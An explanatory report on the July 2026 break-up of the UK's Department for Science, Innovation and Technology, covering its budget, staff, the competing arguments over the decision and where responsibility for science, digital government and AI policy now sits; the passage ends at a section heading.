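# The abolition of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, July 2026

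## What the department did, and what it means to abolish one

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funded most of Britain's public research, made policy on artificial intelligence (AI), online safety and telecoms, and ran the government's shared digital services. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and announced its break-up the same day, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government' on first day*. Science and innovation went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), most digital work to a renamed Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and AI to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC).

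### How a British department works

A department is the basic unit of British central government. The prime minister appoints a secretary of state, a politician who sits in the cabinet, to lead it, and junior ministers under the secretary of state each handle part of the brief. DSIT had five junior ministers at the end of March 2026, three of whom held joint posts with other departments, according to its last annual report and accounts (DSIT, 2026). Ian Murray, who covered digital government and data, also worked for the culture department. Baroness Lloyd, who covered the digital economy, also worked for the business department. James Frith also worked for the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet and coordinates the rest of government. These three departments took over DSIT's work four months later.

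Ministers change often, but civil servants mostly stay. A department's most senior civil servant is its permanent secretary, a post Emran Mian held at DSIT from July 2025. Mian was also the accounting officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for a department's spending. In its accounting officer system statement, DSIT (2026) described how authority over spending passed from Mian to directors general, then to directors and deputy directors. The policy teams worked under the directors general. From April 2026 DSIT had six groups, two of them belonging to the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds online public services and sets standards for them.

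Arm's-length bodies do much of a department's work. Ministers fund or oversee these public organisations but do not run them from day to day, and most have their own chief executive and board. DSIT counted 14 public bodies in 2025-26. The largest by far was UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency for science and research. Others included the Met Office, the mapping agency Ordnance Survey, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection.

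The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for serious risks, was not on that list. The National Audit Office's *An Overview of the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2024) placed it, under its earlier name of AI Safety Institute, among the teams reporting to one of DSIT's directors general. A team inside a department lacks the separate legal identity that a body created by statute keeps whichever minister oversees it, so when the department is broken up, the team goes where ministers send its staff.

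Civil servants use the term "machinery of government change" for a prime minister's decision to create, merge, rename or abolish departments, or to move functions between them. Such a change needs no vote in Parliament. For example, in June 2025 the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, moved responsibility for the cyber security of government and the public sector from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. He informed MPs in a written statement to the House of Commons, *Machinery of Government* (Starmer, 2025), that the change took effect immediately.

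Abolishing a department removes its cabinet seat, its permanent secretary's post and its single budget. The laws it was responsible for stay in force, its programmes normally continue, and most of its officials carry on with the same work under a different minister. The formal transfer of legal powers, payroll and budgets then takes months.

### From Sunak to Burnham

Rishi Sunak created DSIT on 7 February 2023. Its science side came from the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and its digital side largely from the culture department, with some pieces from the Cabinet Office, according to DSIT's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology Annual report and accounts 2024–25* (2025). The culture department had "Digital" in its name from July 2017 until February 2023, according to *All change in government departments for the tech sector* by BCS, the professional body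 for computing.

Sunak's stated aim was to make the country a science and technology "superpower" by 2030. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Heloise Dunlop treats the new department as partly a political signal, both at home and to foreign governments, that these sectors came first. The National Audit Office listed five early priorities for the department, including public research spending that would attract private money and the new online safety law. Officials chose to concentrate on five technologies: AI, engineering biology, future telecoms, semiconductors and quantum. In its first year, DSIT secured British association to Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, and hosted the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park.

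Michelle Donelan led the department under Sunak. After Labour won the July 2024 election, Peter Kyle took over, followed by Liz Kendall in September 2025. Kyle kept the department, which the Conservatives had created. In December 2024 he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the select committee of MPs who examine the department's work, that creating DSIT had been the right thing to do. He also said it was the only department that Starmer had allowed to make significant machinery of government changes (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024).

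The main change came in July 2024, when DSIT took over GDS and two related teams from the Cabinet Office. It took on government cyber security in June 2025 and responsibility for severe space weather, previously held by the energy department, that December. DSIT also absorbed Building Digital UK, which subsidises broadband, in November 2025 and the UK Space Agency in April 2026. Both were already DSIT agencies, so the mergers enlarged the core department but gave its ministers no new responsibilities.

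According to Times Higher Education's *DSIT's likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026), the secretary of state's focus also shifted under Kyle and Kendall, increasingly towards AI and the harm done by social media, and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, was widely seen as the one driving science policy.

DSIT took a long time to integrate the parts it was made from. Until September 2025, more than two and a half years after its creation, it ran separate whistleblowing policies inherited from the Cabinet Office and the old business and culture departments. Internal auditors rated its controls "moderate" for 2025-26 and pointed to repeated machinery of government changes, a new permanent secretary and an internal redesign. Its staff engagement score was 58%, compared with a civil service average of 65%. On 14 July 2026, six days before Burnham took office, DSIT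 published a plan to have outsiders evaluate its board in 2026-27, now that the department was more than three years old.

### The work on the eve of abolition

DSIT was carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, whose 50 recommendations the government had accepted in full. It had named five AI Growth Zones, places meant to attract data centres and research, and committed £1 billion to a twentyfold expansion of the computing power available to public researchers. A Sovereign AI Unit had up to £500 million to back British firms. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, employed over 100 technical staff and held access agreements with the major developers. It accounted for a tiny share of the department's spending. Its planned funding was £66 million in 2025-26, and DSIT set aside £240 million for the following four years, an average of £60 million a year.

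Most of DSIT's money was for science and research. The government had promised £86 billion of public research and development (R&D) spending over the four years from April 2026, and DSIT controlled £58.5 billion of it. UKRI was to distribute £38.6 billion, and £1.2 billion was for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk projects. DSIT also ran national programmes in quantum technology, space and engineering biology. But it shared responsibility for universities with the Department for Education, and it wrote the plan for the life sciences industry with the health and business departments.

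DSIT inherited most of its online safety and telecoms work from the old culture department. It made the policy behind the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of a company's global revenue. Kendall called children's online safety a personal priority, and in the last annual report she listed a ban on social media companies serving under-16s among the government's decisions. The telecoms teams paid for fast broadband in places that commercial networks did not plan to reach. By July 2025, 86% of British premises could get a gigabit connection, up from 47% in September 2021, though commercial building accounts for part of that rise. DSIT was also responsible for data protection law and for a bill, introduced in November 2025, to raise cyber security standards in services such as energy, water and healthcare.

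Digital government was the newest of the four areas and the one the public was most likely to encounter. GOV.UK One Login, a single sign-in for government services, had around 12 million accounts and worked with more than 200 services. GDS had launched a GOV.UK app and a digital identity card for military veterans. GDS also contained the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team that builds AI tools for public services. According to DSIT, Extract, one of the department's AI tools, cut the time needed to process a planning document from two hours to 40 seconds. Responsibility for the proposed national digital ID was already split, with the Cabinet Office leading on policy and DSIT and the Home Office due to design and build the system.

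These areas of work overlapped. Different groups in the department handled AI policy and AI tools for civil servants, and its cyber security work included both regulating private companies and protecting the government's own systems. A minister could settle disagreements between such teams within the department, but after July 2026 departments would have to discuss some of them with each other.

### Staff and money

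DSIT had 3,895 staff on its payroll at the end of March 2026, compared with 2,319 a year earlier. These figures overstate the growth, because the March 2025 count almost certainly leaves out many staff from the incoming digital teams. Sarah Munby, then permanent secretary, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2024 that those teams would probably transfer formally to DSIT's payroll the following summer. Average full-time equivalent staff, a better measure, rose 29% in the core department, from 2,974 in 2024-25 to 3,831 in 2025-26, partly because Building Digital UK's staff moved into the core. Across the core and the agencies together, the increase was 16%.

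At the time of the abolition, Times Higher Education gave DSIT's budget for 2025-26 as £13.9 billion, including £8.8 billion for UKRI and £2.7 billion for EU programmes. These figures match a plan that DSIT (2025) published in April 2025, but that plan covered only R&D and left out broadband and most of the cost of GDS, among other things. The Estimates, the documents by which Parliament authorises each department's spending for the year, give a fuller figure. In the memorandum accompanying its revised Estimate, DSIT (2026) sought £14.5 billion of capital, which for DSIT includes R&D, and £1.2 billion for day-to-day costs.

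Actual spending for the year was £15.5 billion, of which UKRI received £9.65 billion. Payments for Horizon Europe and Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, were £2.04 billion, well below the planned £2.7 billion, partly because DSIT had deferred £180 million to later years. Three-quarters of the money therefore went to UKRI and the two EU programmes rather than to policy teams in Whitehall. GDS spent about £396 million. Staff for the core department and its agencies cost £421 million, less than 3% of the total.

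Arm's-length bodies also award most of the grants. DSIT put grants at about £12.8 billion of the 2025-26 budget, with £9.0 billion awarded by these bodies and £3.8 billion by the department itself. UKRI divides its share further. In the April 2025 plan, £2.4 billion of its allocation was for Research England, which funds English universities, and £948 million was for Innovate UK, which supports companies.

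Under a convention known as the Haldane principle, scientists rather than ministers decide which research projects receive government grants. Ministers control the total funding and its broad purposes, and DSIT had recently tied UKRI's funding more closely to the government's priorities for growth. A researcher with a UKRI grant would have had little reason to notice the change of department in July 2026. The more serious question for researchers was who would argue for the total at the next spending review. DSIT had planned to spend £17.3 billion in 2026-27, the year the break-up interrupted.

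### Where science lived before

Responsibility for science has moved between Whitehall departments for decades, usually as a smaller part of a wider brief. The table shows which department had the main responsibility for civil science and the research councils. Its dates before 2007 are the ones usually given.

| Years | Home of science policy | What it shared the department with |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–1992 | Department of Education and Science (and its successor) | Schools and universities |
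| 1992–1995 | Office of Science and Technology, in the Cabinet Office | Central coordination of government |
| 1995–2007 | Department of Trade and Industry | Business and trade |
| 2007–2009 | Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills | Universities and skills |
| 2009–2016 | Department for Business, Innovation and Skills | Business, universities and skills |
| 2016–2023 | Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy | Business and energy |
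| 2023–2026 | DSIT | AI, telecoms, online safety and, from 2024, digital government |
| 2026– | BIST | Business and trade |

Chemistry World, the magazine of the Royal Society of Chemistry, traces the moves from 2007 onwards and says science was stable before then, with more than 30 years at the Department of Trade and Industry. That seems to be a mistake, since science is usually said to have arrived there in 1995. The magazine's broader complaint is better supported, because science passed through four departments between 2007 and 2026, and none kept it for longer than about seven years. DSIT's closest precedent is the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills, which lasted only two years before a business department absorbed it. Times Higher Education's *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster* also cites this precedent.

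The move to BIST returns science to the arrangement it had for most of the past three decades. Telecoms and online safety have also returned to the culture department, DCMS, which held them before 2023. GDS, which came to DSIT from the Cabinet Office, has moved to DCMS rather than back to the Cabinet Office.

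## How the break-up was decided, and the arguments for and against it

### From press report to fact sheet

In November 2024 Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then a DSIT minister, told a Conservative peer that the Labour government had no plans to revisit DSIT's status as a stand-alone department (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

The first public sign of a change was a Financial Times report, published on 17 July 2026 according to Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. The newspaper reported that officials had been told to draw up plans to close DSIT and move its work to the business and culture departments, according to Ingham (2026), in *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt*. An unnamed Labour source told the newspaper that the work needed to be "mainstreamed" and that DSIT had not been "firing on all cylinders". Burnham was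 also thought to want an AI minister at cabinet level, but Ingham's summary of the plan does not mention AI work going to the Cabinet Office.

The next day, Saturday 18 July (The Stack, 2026), the trade association techUK and the lobby group Startup Coalition published an open letter calling the plan "the wrong change at the wrong time". They argued that a single department gave technology firms one point of contact and an advocate in cabinet. They said breaking it up would slow the work of AISI, the Sovereign AI Unit, GDS and UKRI, and send a "terrible signal" to a sector growing by 10% a year, a line also quoted in ITPro's *UK tech trade associations hit out amidst reports DSIT could be scrapped*. The plans still lacked final approval on 20 July, according to Greenberg's *Will Andy Burnham Scrap DSIT?*.

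Burnham took office that day, and ministers' new job titles were the first visible sign of the outcome. *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), the official list, shows Jonathan Reynolds as Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and Lisa Nandy still at the culture department, with "Digital" back in her title. Liz Kendall left the government and nobody replaced her. Patrick Vallance also left his job as science minister. Kanishka Narayan, DSIT's junior minister for AI, became minister for AI jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department (Markson, *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet*).

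Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, explained the break-up in a written statement to the House on Tuesday 21 July. She named the three destinations for DSIT's work and, according to Huxiu, said the changes would take effect that day where possible. Accounts date the abolition to either 20 or 21 July, probably because the titles came out a day before the statement.

MPs could not question ministers in the chamber about the break-up, because the House of Commons had risen on 16 July and would not return until 1 September. The Lords sat until 23 July, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026), and peers asked the first spoken questions. On 21 July Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, used a private notice question, which seeks a minister's answer at short notice, to ask what assessment the government had made of the abolition and what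 it would mean for AISI, the Sovereign AI Unit, GDS and UKRI, according to Lords Whips' *Oral Questions* (2026). The Business and Trade Committee sent its *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026) on 22 July.

Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent replied for the Cabinet Office. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, she said that AISI would join OPMC, GDS would go to DCMS, and UKRI and the Sovereign AI Unit would go to BIST. UKRI would keep its £9.22 billion budget. The article reported no assessment of the kind Clement-Jones had asked for. Another Liberal Democrat, Mike Dixon, said the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year and Britain roughly 0.3% of that. He asked whether the new structure meant the government would concentrate on the areas where Britain had an advantage. Anderson replied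 that economic growth through technology was a priority, which did not answer his question.

On 22 July the government published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. On 27 July it corrected the business department's abbreviation from DBIST to BIST, the only revision in the page's update log. Most press coverage from the first week therefore uses DBIST.

### What the fact sheet contains

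The fact sheet covers DSIT as part of a wider reorganisation of the centre of government. It announces three new organisations. OPMC houses the prime minister's staff and the core of the Cabinet Office. No.10 North, the part of OPMC in Manchester, is the prime minister's second base and takes charge of devolution and local growth. A OneGov Delivery Agency will run shared services such as civil service recruitment, pensions and security vetting at arm's length from ministers. Two existing departments are renamed BIST and DCMS.

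| Work | Home before July 2026 | New home |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| GDS, telecoms, online safety, misinformation and disinformation | DSIT | DCMS |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | BIST |
| Digital identity policy, Office for the Impact Economy | Cabinet Office | DCMS |
| Investment Security Unit | Cabinet Office | BIST |
| Office for Equality and Opportunity | Cabinet Office | Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government |
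| Public Sector Fraud Authority | Cabinet Office | Department for Work and Pensions |
| Devolution strategy and local growth | Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government; Treasury | No.10 North |

It is only an outline, and the only parts of DSIT it names are GDS and AISI. It doesn't mention UKRI, which spends more than the rest of the department put together, or i.AI, the Met Office, Ordnance Survey or the Information Commissioner's Office. The government gave no staff numbers, costs or dates for the moves. Two weeks later, MPs on the science committee were still asking three secretaries of state where DSIT's teams would end up, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

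Baroness Smith's statement is slightly more specific about DCMS. Global Government Forum listed the headings as digital foundations, digital transformation, digital inclusion and skills, information resilience, and online harms, and concluded that most of DSIT's functions were going to DCMS. That may be right by number of headings, but most of the money goes to BIST with UKRI.

### Who wanted it

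The origin of the decision is uncertain. In City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'*, unnamed people familiar with the discussions say that the idea began in the Cabinet Office and that Burnham's team then approved it. No.10 and DSIT refused to comment, and the report remains unconfirmed. Ben Johnson, a former adviser to several science ministers, told the newspaper that "it came from the cabinet secretary", meaning Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service. He attributed this to resentment among officials at the centre over losing GDS to DSIT in 2024.

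Some of the outcome fits this account. AI strategy and AISI moved to the centre, and the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* notes that the change matches Romeo's plans to use the Cabinet Office to build skills across the civil service. But GDS, whose loss had supposedly caused the resentment, went to DCMS, and the Cabinet Office also gave up digital identity policy. Greenberg also reports that Burnham requested the plans. Both versions could be true if officials suggested the idea and the incoming prime minister asked them to develop it.

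The official documents also leave out the complaint about performance that the Labour source made to the Financial Times. Others made it openly. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, who listed low morale, constant restructuring, questions about leadership and slow progress in important policy areas. DSIT's below-average staff engagement score supports at least the point about morale. In public, though, ministers defended the break-up as a better design.

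### Technology as a separate sector

The government's general argument, made in nearly the same words in Baroness Smith's statement and the fact sheet, is that technology and innovation are "not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of future industry, culture and public services. On this argument, the work belongs with the departments responsible for those areas. According to City AM, Anderson told peers that this would be more coherent and agile than treating science and technology as an isolated issue.

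Few people in the debate dispute that technology matters everywhere. George Freeman, a Conservative former science minister at DSIT, welcomed its closure for this reason. He told Times Higher Education that he wanted research and development embedded across the economy and the whole of government, and "not just an AI deep-tech department focused on Google" (*Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'*, 2026). Greg Clark, another former Conservative science minister, said government had too many silos. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, made the point more gently in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to closure of DSIT*. He said Starmer had made DSIT a "department of pervasiveness", which is a hard job for any department. Lawrence thought it sensible to spread the work out and coordinate it from the cabinet, depending on the execution.

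But a subject can involve every part of government and still justify its own department. Money and law both do, and Britain has a Treasury and a Ministry of Justice. A department can exist to keep scarce expertise together rather than to look after a sector. Dunlop argues that DSIT did this for AI, a broad and badly defined subject, because it could consider AI alongside other new technologies, the infrastructure they run on and the government's own digital strategy. Johnson made a similar point to Times Higher Education, saying that people working on supply chains, research and regulation had been in the same department.

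The new structure puts DSIT's work in three places, so it does not literally embed technology across government. The health, defence, education and transport departments receive none of that work in the fact sheet, and they may now have to deal with three sets of officials instead of DSIT. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball that people in technology policy would have to speak to three times as many people as before. Ball worries that the government has spread AI policy so thinly that nobody can grasp it.

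The government replies that Narayan will attend cabinet and coordinate the separate strands of work. Johnson doubts that one minister can do that. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, complained in a Lords debate on 23 July that AI sovereignty and digital infrastructure now depended on coordination "where before we had effective oversight" (*Digital and Technology Policy*). "Effective" is a little generous to DSIT, since even Dunlop, who defends the department, accepts that it struggled at first to influence the rest of government.

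### Research beside business support

The argument for BIST is more concrete. British universities produce good research and many new companies, but the companies often fail to grow large in Britain. In the fact sheet, the government promises support from basic research through to expanding firms, with closer links to the British Business Bank and the National Wealth Fund, two public bodies that finance companies and infrastructure. In her statement, Baroness Smith described the aim as connecting research with "commercial application and job creation" (quoted in Wilson, 2026, *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions*).

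This part of the plan attracted the most support. Tamara Finkelstein, chief executive of the Royal Academy of Engineering, expected it to improve coordination between UKRI, government departments, industry and investors. She told the Science Media Centre that Britain generates more spinouts and startups than any other European country but has to help them "scale, grow and stay". Freeman hoped the change would help clusters such as satellite manufacturing in Glasgow and semiconductors in south Wales. Clark, who had worked with the departments when they were combined, thought reuniting them could make the whole more powerful. He would also have added universities, but the fact sheet lists no transfer of university responsibilities. The Russell Group of research universities also saw merit in the arrangement, according to Huxiu.

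Diana Beech, a former DSIT adviser, told Times Higher Education that scientists under DSIT had become a little too used to making their case to people who already agreed with them. In a department concerned with growth, Beech argued, they would have to show what research does for productivity and prosperity.

Critics think science will lose the competition for the secretary of state's limited time. Reynolds also has to deal with trade, steel and workers' rights, and Johnson told City AM that science and AI would not "get a look-in" against these. Times Higher Education reported that university leaders had feared, before the announcement, that research would become an afterthought. Universities also worry, according to Huxiu, that a business department under pressure may pay for urgent things first and cut research whose results are years away. Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, asked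 that science be "in no way a junior partner", and the Campaign for Science and Engineering wanted protection for research that has no commercial purpose yet.

Reynolds told the BBC that science would be at the forefront of the department. One good reason to believe him is that science has by far the larger budget. The old business department spent only about £4 billion a year, according to Times Higher Education. But a large budget is also a tempting place to look for savings, and Anderson's assurance about UKRI's money does not extend to the next spending review.

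There is also some reassurance in the fact that British research did not collapse in its earlier decades under business departments, although Dunlop considers DSIT an improvement on that arrangement. Holmes reports that Reynolds called BIST a "genuinely new beast". Science and business have been combined before, so anything new about BIST will have to come from the links with public investment funds.

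### Media, telecoms and GDS

The government argues that DCMS should oversee media, telecoms and online safety together because print, broadcasting and social media are no longer clearly separate. People watch television programmes on video platforms and read newspapers through social networks. The fact sheet adds that DCMS already handles youth policy, which is relevant to children's safety online.

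The government's best argument on regulation is probably that the break-up puts oversight of Ofcom in one department. Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, and DCMS now has all the oversight it used to share with DSIT, as Ball explains. The objection is mostly about capacity. *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, called the aim of embedding technology across the economy "a good one", but warned that the receiving departments might be unable to give their new subjects enough attention. DCMS has to take a ban on social media for under-16s through Parliament while it absorbs teams from DSIT. Coldicutt expects that work to crowd out larger plans for digital public services.

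The government's stated reason for also moving GDS to DCMS is the "inseparable nature of culture and technology", which could justify putting almost any technical team in a culture department. The argument about media does not explain the move, since building online public services has little to do with newspapers or television. Trendall reports that the choice surprised many onlookers.

GDS also needs other departments to do things they would rather not, such as give up their own websites. Ball attributes much of its early success after 2011 to backing from the powerful Cabinet Office, and describes the culture department (DCMS) as small, with little political clout. Holmes objected that GDS would now be part of one department trying to influence the others. That was also true at DSIT, so the fair comparison is between DSIT and DCMS. Digital government was one of DSIT's main purposes, which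 gave it an advantage over DCMS.

Shortly before the break-up, Onwurah's committee examined which department should house GDS. It concluded that the government's digital centre should have been in the Cabinet Office, because every department now depends on digital systems. Dunlop is less sure that the location matters so much, since GDS also struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. No one quoted in the coverage of July and August, including Onwurah and Dunlop, makes a case for DCMS.

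### AI and the prime minister's authority

Responsibility for AI, by contrast, moved closer to the prime minister. According to the fact sheet, OPMC will have an AI Taskforce with a prime ministerial adviser on AI, and the Cabinet Office will lead on AI in the civil service. Philip Torr, a professor of engineering at Oxford, made the case for this to the Science Media Centre. He said that AI affects health, defence and education at once, and that the large decisions involve trade-offs "that can only be made at the centre of government".

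It is a bit strange to argue that technology is too pervasive to have its own department while giving AI, its most pervasive branch, its own minister and taskforce. The two can be reconciled if the centre of government sets direction and departments do the work. The Institute for Government reads the change roughly that way, as an attempt to bring key parts of AI policy closer to the prime minister without a separate centre of power for technology.

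Not all of the work has moved to the centre, however. Narayan answers for AI in two departments, and neither contains GDS or i.AI. Dom Hallas of Startup Coalition thought Narayan was the best person for the job, but told City AM that the abolition was "clearly a bad thing" and questioned whether a three-way split would make delivery harder. Narayan attends cabinet as a minister of state, as Wilson points out, whereas DSIT had a secretary of state who was a full member. AI now has a specialist minister attending cabinet, but no longer has a department with its own budget and staff.

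Being close to the prime minister helps only if he is interested, and Ball lists Burnham's priorities as the cost of living, devolution and social care. A prime minister can quickly settle a dispute between departments, but few disputes about AI procurement will reach him.

Holmes raised a different problem, which is that AISI may have a conflict of interest. It now sits in an office whose job includes getting the public sector to use more AI, so it may come under pressure to find the technology safe enough. The concern is reasonable, but it also applied to DSIT, which contained both AISI and the teams building AI tools for civil servants. The main difference may be that those promoting AI now include advisers working directly for the prime minister.

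### The case against reorganising at all

Many of the most vocal critics objected mainly to the disruption of reorganising, rather than to the new design. UKTN's *UK tech industry warns Burnham against scrapping DSIT* (2026) reported that Matt Clifford, who advised Starmer on AI, called the plan "a big mistake" because it would occupy the most senior science and technology officials at a critical time. He would presumably have said the same about a different three-way split. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, long enough for about three generations of the most advanced AI models. One consultant who works closely with government told Ball that he did not expect to get anything done before September or October.

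Critics of DSIT could make this objection too. John Redwood, a former Conservative cabinet minister, found it difficult to name anything the department had achieved. He had asked a minister what the government was getting from the £3 billion for AI in its own operations, and got no reply. But in *The abolition of a department*, Redwood (2026) gave the closure only limited support, because he expected the tasks and posts to reappear elsewhere at greater cost. He also wanted a costed plan for the transfer, with someone in charge. The fact sheet gives no cost and contains no plan of that kind.

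This argument counts against every reorganisation, including good ones. It would have counted against creating DSIT in 2023, which Dunlop says business and scientists warmly welcomed. But a new structure does have to be much better than the old one, or last a long time, to be worth the disruption. DSIT spent most of its short life integrating its parts, and science has changed departments so often since 2007 that Burnham should not assume BIST will last for decades.

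Onwurah's committee had already considered whether moving GDS again would be worth the disruption. It found that delays caused by the 2024 move from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, together with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung" the government's digital plans. The committee thought the Cabinet Office was the better home for GDS, but called a reversal unrealistic at this stage of the Parliament. Burnham moved GDS anyway, to a place the committee had not discussed.

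Ministers can point to some continuity. According to the Institute for Government, nearly all of BIST's ministers came from the old business department or from DSIT. Vallance returned to chair the AI Taskforce, and Reynolds had been business secretary until September 2025. This experience should save some time in learning the subjects. It is less help to officials who have to change employers and computer systems, or to companies and universities trying to find out whom to contact.

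### Keeping DSIT and backing it

Dunlop argued that if Burnham doubted DSIT could work effectively, he should have given it the backing it needed, because the department had got through the worst of the disruption of being set up and was starting to settle. The techUK and Startup Coalition letter also asked Burnham to strengthen technology leadership at the centre of government. Neither explains in much detail what such support would involve. End State's *Don't scrap DSIT — refocus it* is more specific, at least about digital government. It proposed a sister organisation to GDS's local government team to work with the NHS, a larger fund for shared council software, and a new secretary of state who would treat digital systems as public infrastructure.

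The government could have done much of what it says it wanted without abolishing the department. Burnham could have created the AI Taskforce, appointed an adviser and brought Narayan into cabinet while keeping DSIT. He could also have left GDS alone and moved only online safety and telecoms to DCMS, a move for which the argument about media is fairly strong. Of the four arguments, only the one for putting research beside business support required taking science out of DSIT. Science was most of the budget, so moving it would have left a much smaller department. The case for abolition therefore depends more on BIST than the government's general language about technology suggests.

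Backing DSIT would also have carried risks. Freeguard's list of failings included leadership and morale, which more money or a stronger minister might not have fixed quickly. Atif Syed, who founded the robotics company Wootzano, thought the department needed "a serious overhaul", according to Ingham, and that would have been disruptive too. But an overhaul would have kept the teams together, and the government has not explained why it rejected that course. Dunlop, who called the break-up a mistake, accepts that it is done and now asks Burnham for a clearer account of who is responsible for what.

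## Who is now responsible for AI

Dunlop asked for a clear account of responsibilities, but the government has given one for only part of its work on AI. The July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, sets out which parts of government take over AI strategy, AISI and the use of AI in the public sector, but does not mention AI regulation, computing capacity, the Sovereign AI Unit or copyright. Baroness Anderson told the Lords where the Sovereign AI Unit would go. This report infers who is probably responsible for the other three from ministers' titles, earlier arrangements and who has dealt with each subject since July.

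| AI duty | Home before July 2026 | Home in December 2026 | Minister | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office, through the AI Taskforce in OPMC | Kanishka Narayan | Government statement: *Machinery of Government changes* |
| AISI | DSIT | OPMC | Probably Narayan | Government statement for the home; inference for the minister |
| AI in the civil service and wider public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office, though i.AI is in DCMS | Narayan | Government statement: *Machinery of Government changes* |
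| AI regulation and any AI bill | DSIT | Probably the Cabinet Office | Narayan | Inference |
| Computing capacity and data centres | DSIT | Unconfirmed, probably divided between the Cabinet Office and BIST | Probably Narayan | Inference |
| Sovereign AI Unit (or Fund) | DSIT | BIST | Jonathan Reynolds, probably with Narayan | Minister's answer in the Lords, as reported by Computer Weekly; inference for the minister |
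| Copyright and AI | DSIT's Intellectual Property Office, with the culture department | Unconfirmed, probably BIST with DCMS | Unconfirmed | Inference |

Narayan is the minister for most of this work, but he does not run any of the departments that do it.

### The AI Taskforce

According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), published on 24 July, the AI Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy, carries it out, and leads work to get the public sector using AI. It sits in OPMC with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State and one of Burnham's most senior ministers.

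Narayan leads the AI Taskforce as minister. Patrick Vallance, the former science minister, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. Ollie Ilott, a director general, is the official who leads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The Taskforce reports to both Narayan and Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, who also heads OPMC, according to Penketh's BCS report on the reshuffle.

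This arrangement may work well enough if the minister makes the decisions, the director general manages the staff and the chair gives advice. But Vallance can take a disagreement directly to the prime minister, and until July he was the more senior of the two ministers at DSIT. He sits in the Lords but is no longer a minister, so he cannot answer for the Taskforce there on the government's behalf.

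The government's model for the AI Taskforce is the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which the Cabinet Office describes as an empowered unit with "clear accountability to the Prime Minister". The venture capitalist Kate Bingham chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, although the press release credits Vallance with leading it. Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, pushed for its creation. The comparison is a bit generous to the AI Taskforce. Everyone could see whether the Vaccine Taskforce had obtained vaccines that worked, but it will take years to measure whether the AI Taskforce has transformed public services and spread growth across the country, and those results depend on many other things.

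Ilott gives the Taskforce some continuity because he already knew most of its work when it started. He was a founding director of AISI, and from August 2025 he was DSIT's interim director general for AI. His old government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists AI opportunities and AISI as his two areas of responsibility.

### The prime minister's adviser

Burnham already had an AI adviser, Jade Leung, when he set up the Taskforce. Keir Starmer had appointed her in August 2025, while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and she kept both roles. She reported to the prime minister and DSIT's secretary of state, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*.

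Leung held her two full-time jobs only briefly under Burnham. On 23 September the government announced, in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), that she would give up both at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government promised a new adviser "in due course".

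Downing Street was still looking for a full-time AI adviser on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a report in The Guardian. The adviser would help the government prepare for AI's effect on jobs, particularly junior professional jobs for graduates, and advise Burnham on the most advanced models and on public services. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has taken the post since. Leung's new roles kept her expertise available, but the prime minister had no full-time AI adviser for at least three weeks in the autumn.

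### Narayan's post and what attending cabinet means

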